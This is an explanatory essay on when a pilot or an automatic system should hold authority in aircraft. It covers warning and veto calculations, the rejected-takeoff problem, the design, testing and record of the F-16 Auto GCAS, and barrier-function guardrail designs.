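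| Chance that the human heeds a warning (*r*) | Extra crashes prevented by action, per million moments | False actions per million moments | Largest tolerable *c*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.45 | 100 | 0.0245 |
| 0.98 | 0.196 | 100 | 0.002 |

If an operator heeds three warnings in four, automatic action is worthwhile as long as a false action does less than about one forty-first of the harm of a crash. For an operator who heeds 98 per cent of warnings, that limit falls to about one five-hundredth. If false braking does one-hundredth of the harm of a crash on average, the same machine should brake for the first operator and only warn the second.

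This is the main danger in applying the driving result to the cockpit. Trained pilots with 20 seconds to respond probably have a much higher *r* than drivers with two seconds. Automatic action still prevents more accidents in principle, but the advantage may be too small to justify the false activations.

The limit on *c*/*C* changes in proportion to the other inputs. It rises tenfold if false judgements are cut to one in 100,000 and falls to about a tenth if danger is ten times rarer. Automatic terrain avoidance is therefore easier to justify on an aircraft that usually flies close to the ground than on one that cruises far above it, even if their equipment is identical and their pilots are equally attentive.

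These inputs are hard to measure. At a false-judgement rate of one in 10,000, engineers would need about 300,000 safe moments to observe 30 errors, and they would have to be confident that those moments were representative. A designer should repeat the calculation across the plausible range of values. If the answer changes within that range, the calculation alone can't determine whether the pilot or the system should act.

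### Giving the human a veto

Giving the pilot a veto lets the system act quickly while the pilot can still stop its mistakes, but the pilot will sometimes stop correct actions too.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the machine's actions are wrong, and that carrying out a wrong action does as much harm as stopping a right one. The table compares two people who can veto the machine's actions, again with invented figures.

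| Arrangement | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 1.00% | 0% | 1.00% |
| Veto stops 50% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones | 0.50% | 4.95% | 5.45% |
| Veto stops 90% of wrong actions and 0.2% of right ones | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |

The person in the second row catches half the machine's mistakes and interferes with only one correct action in 20, yet errors rise more than fivefold. Correct actions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so stopping even a small share of them adds many errors.

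The veto reduces errors only if the human is at least 99 times as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one. The ratio is 10 in the second row and 450 in the third. If the machine improves until only 0.1 per cent of its actions are wrong, the required ratio rises to 999, and even the person in the third row would roughly double the errors, from 0.1 to 0.21 per cent. An upgrade can therefore make a previously useful veto harmful, even if the people using it have not changed.

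The required ratio changes when the two errors are not equally harmful. If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as stopping a right one, the ratio falls to 9.9, and the weaker veto is barely worth having. When a collision with terrain is imminent, the ratio has to be far above 99, because stopping a correct pull-up can destroy the aircraft, while a needless pull-up usually only interrupts the flight.

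A pilot who has no time to examine the situation can only guess whether to veto the system's action. The pilot will then stop right and wrong actions at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. If stopping a right action is as bad as allowing a wrong one, the veto does harm whenever the system is right more than half the time.

The information a pilot has matters as much as the time available. In 1985, a Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its rightmost engine failed. The autopilot lowered the left wing to counteract the pull, while the crew concentrated on their falling airspeed. The captain eventually disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand. The aircraft rolled right and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. Inagaki uses the case to show how automation can hide a problem by compensating for it without alerting the crew. The captain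 had the authority to overrule the autopilot and the skill to recover the aircraft, but no clear indication of how much correction he would remove by disconnecting it.

Experiments outside aviation support the same conclusion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks. Combinations tended to beat the better performer when that was the human and to fall short when it was the AI, as expected from the veto calculation. Most of these tasks gave people far more time than a collision warning does, and few involved professionals in physical danger, so the averages cannot be applied to a cockpit. They do show that having a competent person work with a good AI system does not reliably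 improve decisions.

### Comparing the agents by expected value

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a method for deciding whether a human or automation should detect a failure. The calculations above are special cases of it. For each agent, the designer needs the probability of a miss (not responding to a real failure) and the probability of a false alarm. The benefits of right decisions, the harms of wrong ones and the prior probability of a failure are the same for both agents.

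If correct decisions count as zero cost, each agent's expected cost is:

*q* × *M* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *q*) × *F* × (cost of a false alarm)

Here *q* is the prior probability of failure, *M* is the agent's probability of missing a failure, and *F* is its probability of raising a false alarm when nothing has failed. The designer gives the task to the agent with the lower total.

In a hypothetical case, a failure is present on one occasion in 1,000. The pilot misses 10 per cent of these failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions when the failure is absent. An automatic detector misses 1 per cent of the failures but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of occasions when it is absent. The detector leads to less expected harm only if a miss is more than about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the failure is ten times rarer, a miss must be more than about 1,000 times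 as harmful.

In the example, the pilot makes fewer mistakes in total because healthy occasions are so common, but the detector makes fewer of the mistakes that kill people. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which of them should act. Designers who disagree about that choice may agree on all the error rates and differ only on how serious each kind of error is.

The method measures accuracy but not speed. A designer can include speed by counting a correct response that comes too late as a miss. The pilot's *M* then depends on how much time remains, so whether the pilot or the system is the better agent can change from one second to the next.

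Another limitation is that expected value treats a certain small loss and a tiny chance of an enormous one as equal if their averages match. Many regulators and passengers would not accept this. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria partly for this reason, and they also use the method to compare different modes of automation.

### The rejected takeoff

In 2000, Inagaki published a probability model of engine failure during takeoff, a case in which the better choice between pilot and computer changes from one second to the next. Under the model, the pilot should have authority if the engine fails far below the decision speed, V1, and the computer should have it if the engine fails just below V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those two speed ranges, the choice depends on the situation.

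Authority should depend on the aircraft's speed. Suppose the aircraft gains 4 knots every second and the pilot needs three seconds to decide whether the engine has really failed. If the warning comes 40 knots below V1, the pilot has ten seconds, which is enough time to decide. If it comes 8 knots below V1, the pilot has only two seconds. By the time the pilot decides to stop, the aircraft is 4 knots above V1 and may run off the end of the runway.

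Far below V1, the pilot has time to think and may be able to tell a real failure from a faulty indication. Just below V1, hesitation is dangerous because it uses up runway and may make a safe stop unsafe. To deserve authority there, the computer only has to reach an acceptable decision while the aircraft can still either stop or continue, even if it is no better than the pilot at judging engines. Between these two regions, who should act presumably depends on how often the warning is false and how quickly the crew can check it.

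Inagaki also concludes that conventional warnings do little to prevent these accidents, which suggests that better warnings could be a less drastic remedy than moving authority to the system. A conventional warning reports a fault, and the pilot must work out what to do. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested an interface that displayed "Go" or "Abort" when an engine failed, and found it more effective than a conventional one. The pilot kept full authority in that experiment. The message removes much of the time needed to decide, so the pilot mainly needs time to act.

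The model covers only part of the problem. According to *Go No Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1* by OPSGROUP, an organisation through which pilots and flight planners share operational information, engine problems account for less than a quarter of high-speed rejected takeoffs. Other causes include burst tyres, bird strikes, unexplained vibration, configuration warnings and difficulty in steering. Engine failures are also generally easier to identify and usually lead to a confident decision. Automating the decision about engines would therefore offer the least help with the events that crews find hardest to interpret.

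Many airlines brief four reasons for stopping at high speed: engine failure, fire, windshear and an "unsafe condition". The last is hard to judge. According to OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new*, pilots sometimes treat a burst tyre as a sign that the aircraft cannot fly, and brake above V1 when continuing would be safer. It gives the example of a Learjet that overran the runway at Columbia, South Carolina, in 2008. It also cites a study that classed almost half of all high-speed rejected takeoffs as wrong decisions.

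The study counted only takeoffs that crews rejected, so it left out every occasion on which a crew met a problem and correctly continued. Its figure is therefore not the error rate of pilots making takeoff decisions, and does not by itself show that a computer should decide. A computer that blocked braking above V1 would prevent most of the wrong stops. But it would also be hard protection of the kind that drivers resisted, and on the rare occasion when the aircraft could not fly, it would force the crew to continue a takeoff that was bound to fail. Automating this decision would require a sensor that could detect when the aircraft is unable to fly, and a tyre or vibration sensor is a poor substitute.

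### How designers themselves put the case

*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and other Airbus engineers working on military aircraft, presents a more cautious argument than these models. It discusses the Future Combat Air System, a European programme intended to link a new fighter with uncrewed aircraft and other forces. All nine contributors worked for Airbus, and they wrote the paper for a forum that the company had set up with the Fraunhofer research institute FKIE to debate the programme's ethics.

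The white paper distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop decides and acts. A human on the loop monitors a system that decides and acts, and can intervene. A human out of the loop cannot intervene. Azzano and colleagues call for meaningful human control, either in or on the loop, at the most important points of the design. They identify a trade-off between human intervention and operational efficiency, and expect that sub-functions will almost inevitably become more and more autonomous. The FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), a set of slides on the white paper, includes guidance, navigation and control among eight uses for AI.

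Efficiency in combat largely means speed, and a slower decision may still be the better one, so none of this implies that a pilot's participation makes outcomes worse. Azzano and colleagues also warn that faster decisions could escalate a fight, because each side would see its opportunity to act shrinking. Their position is compatible with a system automatically performing a narrow task, such as avoiding the ground, within a mission that a human controls. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol*, the minutes of a later working group, similarly records that how much the machine may take over depends on the context of operation.

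Pilots' representatives have the opposite concern. IFALPA's *AI in Civil Aviation* states that systems based on machine learning must not disempower pilots and must leave them room to manoeuvre and decide. The pilots IFALPA represents have their own authority at stake, but they also know how the equipment behaves in service. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett objects on different grounds. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, she criticises autonomy that "grabs the controls" and reduces humans to passive overseers. She wants designers to treat humans and automation as interdependent members of a team who share responsibility, and she wants the automation to be able to explain its behaviour.

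Her criticism counts against a common compromise, in which the machine does the work and the human watches for its mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them, and had questioned the usual approach of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The veto calculation gives one reason for her doubts, since catching rare mistakes without disturbing correct actions requires very fine discrimination. But a team still needs a rule for the final seconds, when its members have no time to consult each other, and neither Pritchett's proposal nor IFALPA's principle provides one.

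### Where the comparison breaks down

All these calculations compare the error rates of the human and the machine, but those rates alone do not determine how well the two perform together. Suppose a machine misses 2 per cent of dangers and a pilot misses 25 per cent, and either can start the escape. If their errors are independent, only 0.5 per cent of dangers are missed by both. But if the pilot misses everything that the machine misses, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty altitude reading, the pilot prevents no additional accidents.

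People who rely on a machine can also come to share its errors. Inagaki describes a simulator experiment in which 20 students drove with a cruise-control system that could brake only gently, at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. When the car ahead braked much harder than that, the system alerted the driver to take over. The students drove three trials without the alert and seven in which it worked correctly. In the eleventh trial, the car ahead braked hard and no alert came. The students responded significantly late because they had begun to use the alert to decide whether they needed to brake. Anyone judging by their reactions in the first three trials would have overestimated how well they could back up the system later.

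The machine's errors may be correlated too. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's check on the situation and its check on the driver fail independently. That assumption fails if one fault affects both. Errors can also cluster in time. A system may be wrong in 1 per cent of its actions across a fleet because, on a few flights, a damaged sensor makes it wrong in nine cases out of ten. On those flights, a veto helps as long as the pilot is more than one-ninth as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one, so even guessing would be an improvement. A designer relying on the fleet average would have removed the veto. Detecting the bad sensor and disabling the function would deal with the problem more reliably than either keeping or removing the veto.

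Error rates also apply only to the kinds of situation in which they were measured. During a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 calculated how to level off at 2,000 feet while both engines were working and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, which left the aircraft able to climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot, which had no pitch limit in this mode, kept raising the nose to hold the climb it had already calculated. Pitch reached 31.6 degrees before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to prevent the crash.

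The crew should have judged the situation better than the machine, because they knew they had just reduced the engine's power. But they had not noticed the autopilot change mode and could not work out what it was doing. Automatic action is harder to justify in an unforeseen situation, but that favours human control only if the human can understand the situation in time.

Some facts are available only to the pilot, and the most important is what the pilot intends. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had not selected the flight-path-angle mode, so the computer treated the setting as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The crew did not notice the steep descent until the very end, and the aircraft flew into mountainous terrain. The computer followed a clear instruction that did not match what the crew meant, and holding the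 descent rate more accurately would not have revealed the mismatch.

An automated function can detect a mountain ahead and supply a missing escape manoeuvre with little information about the pilot's purpose. It needs much more information to judge that a turn or descent is a mistake, and prohibit it, if a reasonable pilot might have chosen it deliberately. This is another reason, besides the drivers' preferences, to treat omissions and wrong actions differently.

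If a pilot knows that a function will wrongly treat a planned manoeuvre as dangerous, a switch lets the pilot disable the function beforehand, while there is still time to decide. However, a pilot who forgets to turn the function back on loses its protection for the rest of the flight.

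## Setting the moment of intervention: automatic ground collision avoidance

If a fighter pilot faints in a dive, only a system that takes the controls can save them. But pilots who are awake also dive at the ground on purpose, far more often than they are in danger. The engineers who built Auto GCAS therefore had to make it intervene late enough to avoid interrupting deliberate dives, but early enough to save a pilot who has fainted.

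### From predicted path to pull-up

Auto GCAS first has to establish where the aircraft is. The version that American and Swedish engineers tested on an F-16 in 1998 combined satellite and inertial navigation with a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. The system checked the aircraft's position by comparing the contours of that ground with a stored terrain database. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a former flight test engineer who flew in the aircraft, the computer then scanned an area of the database that depended on how the aircraft was manoeuvring, and reduced the heights there to a two-dimensional profile of the ground.

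Meanwhile, a simulation of the F-16 computed the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. It allowed for the fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons on board, and the computer's processing delay. It modelled the roll to wings level in detail and the pull-up more simply, including how much speed the aircraft could trade for height. A steep dive with enough room below it did not trigger a recovery, because the trigger depended on the path the aircraft would follow while pulling out.

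A safety buffer keeps the recovery clear of the ground. In the 1998 version, the pilot selected a minimum height, and the computer calculated the time left before the aircraft would descend below it. Five seconds before an automatic recovery, two chevrons appeared in the head-up display and moved toward each other. If the pilot did nothing, their points met, a voice called "Fly-up!" and the autopilot took over. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the production system starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

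The recovery in the 1998 tests was violent. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose somewhat low, the autopilot first pushed the nose toward the sky, which threw the pilot up against the straps. It then rolled the aircraft upright at 180 degrees a second and, some time after the bank had fallen below 90 degrees, began a 5 g pull-up, which makes the pilot weigh five times as much as normal. The load built at about 4 g per second. If the aircraft was too slow to sustain 5 g, the autopilot pulled as hard as the wings allowed. Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, the system disengaged and a voice announced, "You got it!"

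### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has to meet three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation without interruption.
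3. Prevent collisions.

This order settles what the designer should do when the requirements conflict, though it seems odd for a safety system. Starting the recovery earlier would leave more height to absorb errors, but would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. Pulling harder would save an aircraft closer to the ground, but might injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. The first two requirements limit how hard the system may pull and how often it may interrupt, so the designer has to place the trigger at the last moment when the permitted manoeuvre still clears the buffer.

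Meeting the second requirement also helps to meet the third. A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention that the pilot did not need, because the aircraft was safe or the pilot was about to act. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identify excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the ground collision systems of their time, since pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings. Pilots cannot ignore an unwanted 5 g pull-up, so they will presumably switch off a system that keeps producing them.

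Researchers describe a recovery that avoids this problem as "timely and aggressive". *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) defines this as a recovery in which the aircraft's closest approach to the terrain equals the buffer and at least one control input stays at its permitted maximum until that point. Aggressiveness matters because a gentle recovery has to start earlier, and a pilot who could have waited and pulled harder will regard it as unnecessary.

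In the 1998 tests, pilots flying at terrain typically began to pull up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. This cannot be literally true of a steep dive, where pulling out takes several seconds, so the figure more likely means 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would still have worked. On that reading, an automatic recovery has to begin within those 1.5 seconds, after most pilots would have acted but before it is too late.

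A large aircraft cannot roll and pull like a fighter, so a system with a single escape manoeuvre would have to intervene much earlier. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* proposes calculating three or five escape paths and waiting until terrain blocks all of them. For example, if the aircraft can no longer climb straight ahead but can still turn left into a valley, the system does not need to intervene yet.

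### The 2016 rescue

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied country was practising air combat over the south-western United States when a turn of more than 8 g drained blood from his brain and he lost consciousness. His F-16 fell into a dive with its engine in full afterburner. His instructor, flying another F-16, called "recover" several times. The trainee remembered waking to that call and pulling back on the stick, but Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright.

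The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the dive began at 17,000 feet and reached 55 degrees nose down, and that the recovery started at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. That speed is 1,097 feet a second, which at 55 degrees gives a descent rate of about 900 feet a second.

The height lost in the pull-up depends on the speed *V*, the dive angle *γ*, the load factor *n* (here 5) and the acceleration of gravity *g*. The dive angle shrinks at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos *γ*)/*V*, while the aircraft descends at *V* sin *γ*. Adding up the descent until the aircraft is level gives:

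height lost = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

With these figures, *V*²/*g* is about 37,400 feet and the logarithm is about 0.101, so the aircraft loses about 3,800 feet. The calculation assumes that:

- the wings are already level and the full 5 g is available at once
- the speed stays constant, and 650 knots is the true speed through the air
- the flight path is as steep as the nose.

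The aircraft could not reach 5 g at once. If the load rose from 1 g at the rate recorded in 1998, reaching 5 g took a second, which added about 450 feet to the height lost, as much as a half-second delay would. Rolling upright might have taken another half second. These corrections raise the estimate to between 4,200 and 4,700 feet.

Shapiro reports that the aircraft descended to under 4,400 feet, so it lost a little more than 4,300 feet after the recovery began. The estimate is therefore about right, but the close match is partly luck. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the pilot added to the pull as he regained consciousness, which would have reduced the altitude loss. If the 650 knots came from an ordinary airspeed reading, the true speed was about a tenth higher and the loss in a 5 g recovery about a fifth greater.

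The aircraft would have lost another 900 feet for each second of delay. If the recovery had started five seconds later, which is the pilot response time assumed in TCAS, it would have ended below sea level. A warning would have been even less use to the trainee. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts the total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, and an aircraft falling at 900 feet a second drops from 17,000 feet to sea level in 19 seconds.

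Shapiro writes that the student would have been dead in less than four seconds. That time cannot be counted from the start of the recovery, because an aircraft less than four seconds from impact in such a dive would have been less than 3,600 feet above the ground, too low for a 5 g recovery.

The same formula shows why a pilot may think Auto GCAS intervenes too soon. At 9 g, the pull-up would have taken only about 1,900 feet. A conscious pilot prepared to pull that hard could have waited about two seconds longer than a system limited to 5 g.

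### Tests and nuisance tuning

In the autumn of 1998, the joint team flew 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at the sides of mountains, to find out whether the system could prevent the usual ground collisions without getting in the way of normal missions. The Swedish air force was particularly interested because it routinely flew as low as 100 feet above mountainous terrain and had about twice the US Air Force's rate of such accidents. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) explains that a research F-16 had flown a simpler system earlier, while the new tests used an aircraft representative of production aircraft.

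*Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a demonstration flight in which the test pilot set the minimum height to 50 feet and flew at about 200 feet and 520 to 560 knots. He crossed power lines and ridges, rolling upside down to pull the aircraft down the far side of the ridges, and had no nuisance activations. When he set the minimum to 200 feet and just grazed it over a peak, the system gave only a brief, mild bump. To simulate a blackout, he entered a 5 g turn at 20,250 feet and let the nose drop. The system intervened at about 12,200 feet, and the aircraft's lowest point was 280 feet above the minimum.

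The team could run such tests safely because it raised the minimum height, so the system treated a height well above the terrain as ground level. Engineers on the ground could call off a run, and the pilot could start a recovery at any time by squeezing the gun trigger. In the 30-degree dives at a mountainside, no test pilot would set the minimum below 100 feet. The tests therefore give good evidence of how accurately the system predicted a recovery, but less evidence of how pilots would react when it acted at the last moment above real ground.

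The system did not enter service for another 16 years. A version had been working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data recorded accidents but not flying hours. When he added the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or was incapacitated, as Shapiro relates.

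The next major tests ended in 2010. Shapiro counts 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours, while *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports more than 2,000. Fabara's total may include recoveries that pilots started themselves, because the same project tested a button for pilots who know that they are disoriented. Even after 1,670 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be nearly 0.2 per cent, and it could be higher in service if the tests did not resemble real emergencies.

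After 2010, engineers made small changes to the predicted paths, recovery manoeuvres, height buffers and cockpit displays. Fabara reports that the changes were meant to protect against more collisions and to reduce nuisance activations. More accurate prediction can do both, because the designer can remove the part of the buffer that covered the earlier prediction errors. Reducing the buffer without improving the prediction would prevent some nuisance activations but allow more collisions.

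### How test pilots changed their minds about override

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the 1998 team initially let them override the recovery at any time. Testing changed the team's view. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, said that even a slight override in the wrong direction would take the aircraft through the minimum height. In some recoveries, an override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft descend hundreds of feet further. This is plausible, since an aircraft descending at 900 feet a second loses 270 feet in that time even if the override only delays the pull-up.

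After this experience and discussions with F-22 test pilots, the team locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to what the wings could sustain, or end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The system had hard protection in roll and yaw, and soft protection against pushing the nose down. The paddle switch preserved the pilot's final authority but required a deliberate act, so a confused pilot was less likely to cancel the recovery by accident. Pilots could also end a recovery at any time in the later F-16 system that Fabara describes.

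NLR, the Dutch aerospace research institute, recommends seriously considering similar systems for wider use, and lists the team's experience with override among the potential hazards. An airliner crew would have the same reason to want an override. Whether the same lockout would suit them depends on how often the system intervened wrongly, which tests on fighters cannot show.

Skoog, who later managed the project at NASA, also recalls in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that ordinary pilots resisted the system at first but completely changed their minds within weeks of its introduction. He cites no survey, and he had spent years promoting the technology. His remark is a reason to expect that good performance in service wins pilots over, but it is weak evidence of how many trust the system or how much. To measure trust, researchers would have to question the same pilots before and after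 the introduction, and count how often they switched the system off or cancelled a recovery.

### Credited saves and predicted ones

The number of credited saves depends on the source and the date.

| Source | Period covered | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thuloweit | To August 2016 | Not stated | 4 |
| Altunkaya and Özkol | To 2019 | 7 | 8 |
| AFRL | From September 2014; page undated | 11 | 12 |
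| Lockheed Martin | From late 2014; page undated | 12 | 13 |

The third row comes from *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system. It describes the system's 2019 transfer to the F-35 as a past event. Lockheed Martin's page still describes the transfer as planned, but its count is too high to fit the 2019 total, so the company probably updated the number but not the text. The highest credited total is therefore 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, at an unknown date in or after 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows the system still in use on 31 March 2026, but the total should not be quoted as the figure for that year.

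In 2012, Fabara reported a projection that the system would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of credited saves already exceeds the 10 people projected. Lockheed Martin cites an estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet. Asia Times reported no saves on the F-35A, the Air Force's version, apparently in mid-2020, when 92 per cent of American F-35As had software that could run the system.

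AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Fabara reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. The claim therefore implies that the system would have prevented 23 or 24 of those deaths. This is a judgement about past accidents that nobody can check by observation.

A credited save is better evidence, but it also depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when a conscious pilot might have pulled up within the next second. A system that acts at the last moment will always produce some of these harder cases. The count of saves also leaves out how often the system intervened unnecessarily. To judge the design as a whole, the Air Force would need that number and the flying hours, the kind of denominator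 Mapes found missing in 2003.

### When the system cannot help

The simplest failure is that an aircraft lacks the system. In 2001, Major Aaron George, a test pilot with the squadron that later tested the production version, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their aircraft hit the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who commanded the squadron in 2016, told Thuloweit that Auto GCAS could have saved them, but their aircraft did not have it. His opinion is informed, but it is not the finding of an accident investigation.

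An aircraft fitted with the system may also fly without its protection. The 1998 version went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the air-refuelling door or selected alternate flaps. Without standby, it would have treated every landing as an emergency, but standby also left the aircraft unprotected against hitting a hill during an approach with the gear down. The system switched itself back on when the pilot raised the gear, so pilots could not forget to reactivate it.

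According to The Aviationist, Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle even when it is active, so it may not be able to make the best recovery from a dive that calls for lower engine power. The 2016 aircraft dived in full afterburner. The height lost grows with the square of the speed, so a dive 10 per cent faster would have needed about 21 per cent more height. An aircraft may also be too slow to climb away after the pull-up. In that case the 1998 version gave the spoken warning "Power! Power!", which does not help an unconscious pilot.

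### Switching and gradual intervention

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller or a pilot when a safety limit is about to be crossed. Engineers then only need to show that the monitor and the recovery are safe, rather than check everything the pilot or controller might do. The pilot has full control until Auto GCAS triggers, and the autopilot has nearly all of it afterwards. Other designs limit the pilot's commands gradually as the danger gets closer, and many of them use barrier functions.

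A barrier function gives each state of the aircraft a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For ground collisions, Altunkaya and Özkol use the height above the buffer:

*b* = aircraft height − (terrain height + buffer height)

In the simplest case, the control system must keep the rate of change of *b* at or above −*γb*, where *γ* is now a positive constant chosen by the designer. The aircraft may approach the limit, but more and more slowly as *b* shrinks, so *b* never falls below zero. The function *b* is a control barrier function only if, everywhere in the safe region, some control input available to the aircraft satisfies this condition.

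The pilot's stick changes the vertical acceleration first and the height only later, so avoiding the ground requires a condition that includes acceleration. Over flat ground it is:

*a* + *k*₂*v* + *k*₁*b* ≥ 0

Here *a* is the upward acceleration, *v* is the climb rate, which is negative in a descent, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive constants. Suppose *k*₁ is 1, *k*₂ is 2 and the aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second. Then *a* must be at least 200 − *b*. The pilot may continue the dive while the aircraft is more than 200 metres above the buffer. If it were still descending at that rate 150 metres above the buffer, it would need an upward acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity.

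These constants would not suit every dive. If the aircraft descended twice as fast, the condition would trigger a pull-up at twice the height, but stopping the descent with the same acceleration would take four times the height. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore vary the constants with the aircraft's bank, pitch and speed. At each moment, the computer chooses the pitch rate closest to the pilot's command that satisfies the condition. A second layer keeps the result within the aircraft's limits, and the system rolls the wings level whenever it changes the pitch command.

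In simulations of 850 random dives over flat ground, with a buffer of 100 metres, the system prevented a collision in 849. The lowest height averaged 100 metres, so the recoveries were about as late as the design allowed. In the one failure, the aircraft started 1,121 metres up, banked at 97 degrees and diving 65 degrees nose down at 330 metres a second. It crashed even though the system commanded a 9 g pull-up for about six seconds. By the formula used for the 2016 rescue, a perfect 9 g pull-up would have taken about 770 metres. That left about 350 metres, or little more than a second at that descent rate, for the aircraft to roll upright and build up the load. It was probably already unable to recover when the simulation began.

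The success rate of 99.88 per cent applies to this set of random dives and does not measure the reliability of a system in service. No pilots took part. Altunkaya and Özkol judged whether a recovery would be a nuisance by its timing and by how closely the commands matched an ideal shape. In a separate simulation, a conscious pilot kept trying to dive through the buffer. The system prevented this, but its pitch commands switched rapidly back and forth.

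Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested gradual intervention in a real aircraft, the VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments with flight controls. Their system, Guardrails, continually predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began immediately, much as Auto GCAS does. Auto GCAS uses its prediction to decide when to switch, while Guardrails uses the smallest safety margin *m* on the predicted path to mix two commands:

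command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

where *λ* = e^(−*β* × max(0, *m*))

*λ* is close to zero far from the limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to one at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command. The constant *β* sets how suddenly *λ* rises. The table uses invented figures for a pilot who commands 0 g, which lets the aircraft fall, and a backup manoeuvre of 4 g.

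| Safety margin | Resulting load, *β* = 0.002 per foot | Resulting load, *β* = 0.02 per foot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.5 g | 0 g |
| 500 ft | 1.5 g | 0 g |
| 100 ft | 3.3 g | 0.5 g |
| 0 ft | 4 g | 4 g |

With the smaller constant, the system is already changing the pilot's command noticeably 1,000 feet from the limit, whereas with the larger one it doesn't intervene until the last few hundred feet, and then does so much more abruptly.

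Singletary and colleagues flew 14 tests on five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to exceed limits on load, altitude and position, separately and in combination. Guardrails kept the aircraft above an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet and inside a boundary on the map. The measured load briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of 1 g because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the model. A mathematical guarantee of safety holds only as far as the model matches the aircraft, so the designer still needs a buffer.

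When the pilot kept pushing toward the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the guardrails. The guardrails also became active relatively far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues explain that they could reduce the oscillation by taking more authority from the pilot near the limit, but they had prioritized leaving the pilot enough authority.

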